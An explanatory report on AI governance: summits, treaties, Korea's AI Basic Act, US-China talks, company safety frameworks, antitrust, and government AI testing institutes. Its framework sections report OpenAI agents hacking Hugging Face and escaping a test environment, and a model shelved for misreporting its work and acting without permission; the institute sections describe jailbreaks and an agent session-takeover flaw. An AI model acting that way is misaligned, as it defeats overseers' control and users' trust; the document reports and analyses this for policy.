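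The summit series also has no permanent staff. Each host chooses the agenda, and the deadline for the Seoul commitments fell at a meeting whose host had other priorities. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, discussed making the series more of an institution so that its impact would last. The ITU also reported that a civil society group released a tracker of the Seoul commitments after the deadline passed. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained some signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, and has not changed since. It lists who agreed to the commitments, but a record of who complied would be much more useful.

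A secretariat alone would not solve the problem. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers led to the Hiroshima process, a scheme under which companies voluntarily report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries with a large permanent staff. Officials updated the scheme in May 2026, but the nine declarations G7 leaders adopted at Évian a month later didn't mention it, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* noted. Officials can keep collecting reports, but companies have less reason to prepare them carefully if the leaders have lost interest.

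Governments did not have to report to anyone on what they had done since the last summit. The declarations their ministers signed also came with no budget, statute or agency to carry them out. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The answer fits the view that voluntary schemes reduce the pressure for law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the same commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

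### A treaty and a national law

Governments can agree on binding rules by consensus. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Countries outside Europe can join. Unlike the summits, the treaty provides for a permanent conference of its members and requires each member to report, within two years of joining, on what it has done.

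The negotiators reached agreement by exempting a great deal. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". A frontier developer testing an unreleased model would therefore mostly fall outside the treaty, although the Seoul commitments cover that stage.

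Signing such a treaty signals that a country intends to join, but the country must ratify it before the duties bind. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A year after it opened, more than a dozen governments had signed, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, but none had ratified. Unlike the summit declarations, the convention can create binding duties, but it too lacked domestic follow-through.

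South Korea is a better counterexample, because its parliament passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the Seoul summit. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Companies whose systems affect areas such as health care, hiring or loans must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct violations.

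The act has a definite duty, a legal basis and a body with power to inspect, but its sanction is very weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Even if the ministry caught every breach, the fine alone would deter only breaches worth less than $20,000 to the company. The ministry can fine a company for skipping the safety duty only after the company disobeys an order. An order to stop could cost a large developer far more than the fine, so the act's deterrent effect depends largely on whether the ministry is willing to issue one.

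Korean lawmakers had been working on AI bills for years and merged many of them into the act, so it can hardly be called a product of the summit. Hosting the summit may have raised the subject's profile, but nothing in the Seoul Declaration required them to legislate.

### What the summits achieved anyway

Enforceable rules may be the wrong measure of the summits. Wildeford defends them as a place for governments to meet, learn where the technology stands and decide how to make policy. Their most substantial product of this kind is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. About 100 experts wrote the first edition, with backing from more than 30 countries, the UN and the EU. A second edition followed in February 2026, and Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.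 Legislators in small countries can now use the report, rather than rely on AI companies, to learn whether models can help with cyberattacks.

The experts also examined the Seoul promises in one of the shorter updates they publish between editions, reproduced in the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). They too counted 12 companies with frameworks, and found that implementation could be mixed. The summits had no monitoring system, but the scientific report has done a little of the monitoring.

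The summits also produced a shared vocabulary, which is harder to measure than their other results but may matter more for law. "Frontier AI", "severe risks" and "thresholds" were specialist terms in 2023. The Seoul text gave companies and governments in many countries a common pattern: name a dangerous capability, test for it, and decide in advance what to do if it appears. Zhang and colleagues found that company frameworks built on this pattern have since informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. Anthropic had already published the first such policy in September 2023, but the Seoul summit turned a practice of a few American and British laboratories into an international expectation.

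China's three Seoul signatories published nothing, but seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed domestic AI safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised safety assessments before release and testing throughout a model's life. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". These promises are as voluntary as the Seoul ones, but they mean that Chinese and Western companies now describe the problem in similar terms, which any later agreement between their governments would need.

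Defenders of the summits cite contact between governments as a third benefit. At Bletchley, American and Chinese officials shared a stage to discuss catastrophic risk at a time when the two countries had no official dialogue about AI. This argument is difficult to test because it is hard to know what such meetings prevent or make possible.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to use a different forum. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the US and China, in 2027. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and called for agreement on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in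 the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

This list is most of what exists in writing. There is no draft agreement, and no other government has signed anything. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

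The first and last guardrails are aims, and nobody could say exactly when a company had met them. The other two could become duties. Independent checking would go further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved. Incident reporting needs a deadline and a definition of an incident. The same government announcement gives a legislative example, Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and introduce tougher fines for those that cut corners.

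The first guardrail also faces a technical problem, because governments can agree that humans must stay in control without knowing how to test whether a system meets that requirement. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

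In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) supports the plan but argues that it needs backing from the US and China. Needing both countries brings back the problem of consensus. The G20, like the summit series, has a rotating presidency and no permanent secretariat, so Britain would have one year before another country set the agenda.

In Britain, Burnham's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government now intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first is defensible, since a country acting alone may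 lose investment and can do little about models that companies build elsewhere. But it delays a law that Parliament could pass by itself until there is a deal, which would need the agreement of Washington and Beijing.

### The talks between the United States and China

The two countries have also been talking directly. China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States after President Trump's visit in May 2026 (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Reuters described the session planned for mid-September as the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

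At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In China's written account, which was vaguer, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)).

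The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but didn't define it, and the two governments would struggle to write a rule about something neither has defined. The US had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, which gave each side new reason to suspect that the other's safety proposals served its own competitive interests.

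Even a sincere agreement between leaders needs officials to carry it out. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". It also says the American side loses much of its bureaucratic leadership whenever the administration changes. Under Biden, the National Security Council and the State Department ran the earlier dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the current one.

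Bessent also reported the most specific result from Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. For example, a human who approves a list of a thousand targets in an hour is involved, but perhaps with less oversight than most people would want.

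Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

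## Company safety frameworks under competition

A company's safety framework can be expensive to follow because it may require the company to hold back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one. OpenAI revised its framework with this problem in mind in 2025, as did Anthropic in 2026.

### From threshold to decision

Most frameworks follow the same steps as the Seoul commitments. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests each new model against it, adds safeguards if the model reaches it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

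OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold could make known routes to such harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could open up entirely new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

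In 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, which was still in development, might be good enough at hacking to warrant that rating. It then began monitoring everything Astra did with software tools, which it had previously required only in training and testing, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September further tests had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards than any earlier OpenAI model.

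Company insiders make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of staff from different departments reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A board committee can also delay a release over safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update for the Paris summit.

The tests leave room for judgement too. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). When a result is unclear and a rival is about to launch, a company has a strong incentive to interpret the result in its own favour.

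### Anthropic's promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic promised to stop training models if its safety work fell behind. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer quoted this passage when Anthropic dropped it. The October 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Both versions applied regardless of what other companies did.

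Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For the less extreme dangers, Anthropic's plans are close to the industry recommendations. If a model could help someone with a science degree make a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard.

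Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own commitments are much further apart for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all its critical development work, examine its models for bad behaviour and publish the results. A company could do all of these useful things and still release a model that falls short of the recommended standard.

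Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay, but only while it keeps that lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability is being careful, it will match their caution. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

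Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument is partly convincing, since the total risk depends on every developer. However, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before competition had forced the choice. The argument also leaves out the company's own effect on the race. A leading developer that keeps going pressures the others to do the same, and a visible pause might give legislators a reason to act.

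In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document and that it published the change. But a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that can amend the promise at any time can do so before then.

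In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. (It was free to do that before it had a policy at all.)

The new version of Anthropic's framework does promise more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot, an outside organisation must review a fuller version and publish its comments. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were safe. The board must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

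Some laws that drew on company frameworks require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. But Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal obligations in documents separate from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. This separation probably makes it easier to drop a voluntary commitment without breaking the law.

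### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI made an allowance for competition ten months before Anthropic did. Its first framework, from December 2023, let it release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards. The April 2025 revision added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

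OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's retreat is smaller than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

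The sentence still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The main danger is that, if several companies had such a clause, one careless release would allow a second company to lower its requirements, and the second release could then give a third company an excuse to do the same. The condition about overall risk might not stop this, because each company could argue that it was adding little to a danger that already existed. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

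### When OpenAI held back

In 2026 OpenAI gave up research time or computing power for safety reasons at least three times. In August it said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and had put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. Its AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and it suspected that Astra was reaching the Critical level. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. OpenAI said the costs and delays to its research were great. Fortune reported that in September OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again, and the company paused training for a second time.

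On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish harder tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

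OpenAI shelved its newest AI model, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a product that is otherwise ready to sell. No law required OpenAI to run the safety tests, and researchers inside the company raised the concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

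It is weaker evidence that a company will hold back to protect people other than its customers. An assistant that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and paying customers would be the first to suffer. The British finance study suggested that reputation works best when the people harmed are a company's own customers. The training pauses are more relevant to whether a company will protect outsiders, though each came only after OpenAI's agents had escaped.

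OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when companies faced new demands for accountability (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The commercial cost may have been modest, because OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Still, OpenAI maintains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

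It is also unclear whether the published framework required the decision, because its thresholds cover a model's capabilities and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its behavior. Jain's "bar" was presumably an internal rule, which outsiders cannot read and so cannot hold the company to.

### Promises with a penalty

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by The Anh Han and colleagues, uses it to model developers racing for supremacy in some area of AI. Each developer can act safely or take risks. The paper compares two ways of using sanctions. In one, an authority punishes every developer that takes risks. In the other, developers choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that join and then break it are punished.

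An example with two firms shows how the second approach could work better. The numbers are invented and represent each firm's expected profit, allowing for the chance of a ruinous accident.

| What the firms do | Dangerous technology | Low-risk technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One is careful, one rushes | Careful firm 2, rushing firm 8 | Careful firm 4, rushing firm 10 |
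| Both rush | 3 each | 8 each |

With the dangerous technology, if one firm is careful, the other earns 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If the first firm rushes, those payoffs fall to 3 and 2. Each firm therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 3, when both could have earned 6 by being careful.

A penalty of 5 for anyone who rushes solves this. Rushing past a careful rival now earns only 3, so both firms are careful and earn 6 each. But when the technology is low-risk, the same penalty leaves both firms worse off, a problem Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Both firms would otherwise rush and earn 8 each. The penalty reduces the payoff from rushing to 5 against a careful rival and 3 against a rushing one, so both firms choose care and earn 6 each.

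The penalty could instead apply only to firms that sign a pact, which takes effect only if both sign. With the dangerous technology, both firms do better by signing, because each earns 6 with the pact and 3 without it. Once they have signed, a firm that cheats earns only 3 (8 minus the penalty of 5), so both comply. With the low-risk technology, neither firm signs, and each earns 8. The firms choose the right level of caution in both cases, and the regulator never has to know which technology is dangerous.

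Han and colleagues reached a similar result in a much more general model. Voluntary commitments backed by sanctions, from either other developers or an institution, led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-term race scenario they considered.

The example depends on several assumptions that may not hold for frontier AI. One is that cheating is likely enough to be detected. Cheating gains a firm 2 and the penalty is 5, so the pact deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 40%. Another is that every serious competitor joins. If a third firm stays out and rushes, the two that signed have to be careful while competing with a firm that isn't, which is the problem Anthropic described.

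The most doubtful assumption is that the firms' profits reflect all the harm. Suppose that when both firms rush with the "low-risk" technology, outsiders lose 10. The firms earn 16 between them, but society gains only 6, compared with 12 if both were careful. Neither firm would sign, so the blanket penalty would do better. Since many of the worst harms from AI would fall on third parties, this is a serious objection to leaving the choice to developers.

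The result also gives little support to current company frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, and nobody fines it for breaking or rewriting that framework. In the example, a promise without a penalty changes nothing because cheating still earns 8. The model supports a joint agreement with sanctions, but American competitors who want one face a legal problem.

### The antitrust problem

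American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the usual example, but an agreement to delay better products can also hurt customers. A company may slow down on its own, so OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would risk breaking the law if it agreed with Google that both would hold back their models.

Companies that agree to limit competition for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. Companies have more freedom to develop shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models would probably carry less legal risk than one on how fast to improve them.

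On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of subscribers across the country, alleging an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

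The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety, but say the law does not allow rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

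The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. Four executives endorsed an idea in public, which is different from promising each other to delay particular models. Yet the suit could discourage careful companies even if it fails. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the subscribers sued, and Beaumont's report described that decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company acted on its own test results or as part of a deal.

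Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies or at least made them possible, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

A waiver would be hard to keep narrow. Companies allowed to discuss when to delay a model will learn about each other's release plans, and a delay that protects the public can also keep profits high for the leading company. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which talks they consider lawful, but that wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

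OpenAI has continued to push for shared rules anyway. In late November it proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a company which holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, the same reason Anthropic had given in February. The proposal did not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

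A statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't making a deal with each other. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI had already asked for regulation three days before Amodei's essay. Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national safety requirements. He also promised to work with other companies on voluntary standards in the meantime, with or without the government's support.

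## National AI safety institutes: testing without legal powers

A company that follows a safety framework tests its own models and judges the results. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, give governments a second opinion. The two best-known institutes are in Britain and the United States. In both countries, a company chooses whether to submit a model for testing before release, and the institute can't block the release whatever it finds.

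### The British and American institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had set up that spring. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said at the outset that the institute was not a regulator. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and shifted its focus away from subjects such as bias and towards crime and national security.

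At about the same time, the US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement standards. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop thought the centre's main role was largely unchanged. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, better captures the technology's promise. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

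| | Britain's AISI | America's CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A "tiny" division with no permanent director |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The American budget and the comparison with Britain come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Britain's latest budget provided another £500 million, split between frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

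The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They gave it access to major new models before and after release so it could test them and suggest improvements. Under its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still relies on voluntary agreements. It must concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Its test results could be useful evidence for such regulation, which puts its staff in an awkward position.

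CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't published it. CAISI has a role in that framework, so outsiders can't fully tell what its job is.

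The institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members, including the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched in November 2024. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network can't require a company to submit a model or a government to act on a result.

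### One test from start to finish

The first test the two institutes published together, in 2024, was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test is old by AI standards, but the institutes described it in unusual detail.

Anthropic let both institutes use the model before releasing it. They tested it in four areas (biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards) and compared it with models already on the market. The institutes said their time and resources were limited, and warned that more time might have changed their conclusions.

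| What the institutes tested | New model | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving 40 public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% |

For the safeguards test, the American and British testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model answers something it should refuse. The Americans got past the safeguards in most cases, and the British did so routinely.

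Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, after concluding from its own tests that its existing protections were adequate. The institutes published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after customers began using the model.

If Anthropic had refused to take part, neither institute could have done much. They could have told ministers about the refusal or announced it publicly. They could also have waited for the release and then tested the model as ordinary customers. The same was true after they had broken the safeguards. They could advise Anthropic to delay, but Anthropic would have broken no law by ignoring them. (In fairness, rival models had similar weaknesses, so a delay would probably have done little for public safety.)

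Cooperation can still produce quick results. In 2025 testers at the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. Together the flaws could let an attacker take control of the agent's session, and the testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, far less time than a formal enforcement case would have taken. But OpenAI had good reason to act, because the flaw endangered its own customers and was cheap to repair. Cooperation is harder to secure when a finding would cost a company months of sales.

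### Why testing does not turn into regulation by itself

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can buy the cars from a dealer, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's consent. The law also sets pass marks, such as a limit on a score calculated from the forces on the dummy's head. A manufacturer whose cars break the rules can face a recall.

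An AI institute can test a model that is already public without the developer's cooperation. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it for anyone to download. Before release, however, an institute needs the company to give it access. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie criticises AISI because it can neither compel a company to engage nor act if it discovers a serious risk.

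Consent can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the company. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the decision in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. So for a time, Britain's access to American models depended on the goodwill of the US government as well as on the developers.

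Politicians can easily rename or redirect both institutes, because they began as government initiatives without a statute that fixed their duties. In October 2026 the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to two of its own, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders could more easily notice any softening if the centre published its results again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people shouldn't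 have to take high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith".

Even an institute with guaranteed access to models would need a pass mark before it could fail one. The 2024 test compared Claude's hacking ability with that of other models, but didn't establish whether Claude was too dangerous to sell. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that lets different testers compare scores, but somebody still has to decide which score is unacceptable. That decision is partly political, because it concerns how much risk the public should bear. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, points out that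 experts also disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

Any fixed limit would also become outdated quickly. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister. The newest models were improving even faster. If the five-month doubling continued for the two years it might take to pass a law, the tasks would become about 28 times longer.

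### What a test result can prove

Current tests make it difficult for a regulator to prove that a model has a banned ability, and for a company to find out in advance whether it is complying. If a law banned the release of any model that could break into a certain kind of computer network, for example, the regulator might have to prove to a sceptical court that a particular model could do this.

One problem is that a score depends on how hard the testers try. If a model has probability *p* of completing an attack on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

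1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time would probably fail if tested once. Its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty. A criminal can try fifty times, so a legal test that allowed only one attempt would badly understate the risk.

Testers can also let the model work for longer. AISI researchers studied this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), using a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. Raising the limit on how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model could process during the attack from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. The result therefore depended on the limit the testers set as well as the model's ability.

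The same applies to safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing, found that its staff could get around the protections of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, had risen from minutes to hours, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. This is progress, but it also means that a tester who stops after an hour might certify a model that could be broken with a few more hours of work.

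Small tests add statistical uncertainty. On the 40 hacking puzzles, 32.5% and 35% correspond to 13 and 14 solved, so Claude and the best comparison model differed by only one puzzle. If the 40 puzzles were a random sample of similar ones, the usual 95% margin of error for a score of 13 would be about 15 percentage points either way. A regulator who set the limit at 40% couldn't say with much confidence whether the model was above or below it.

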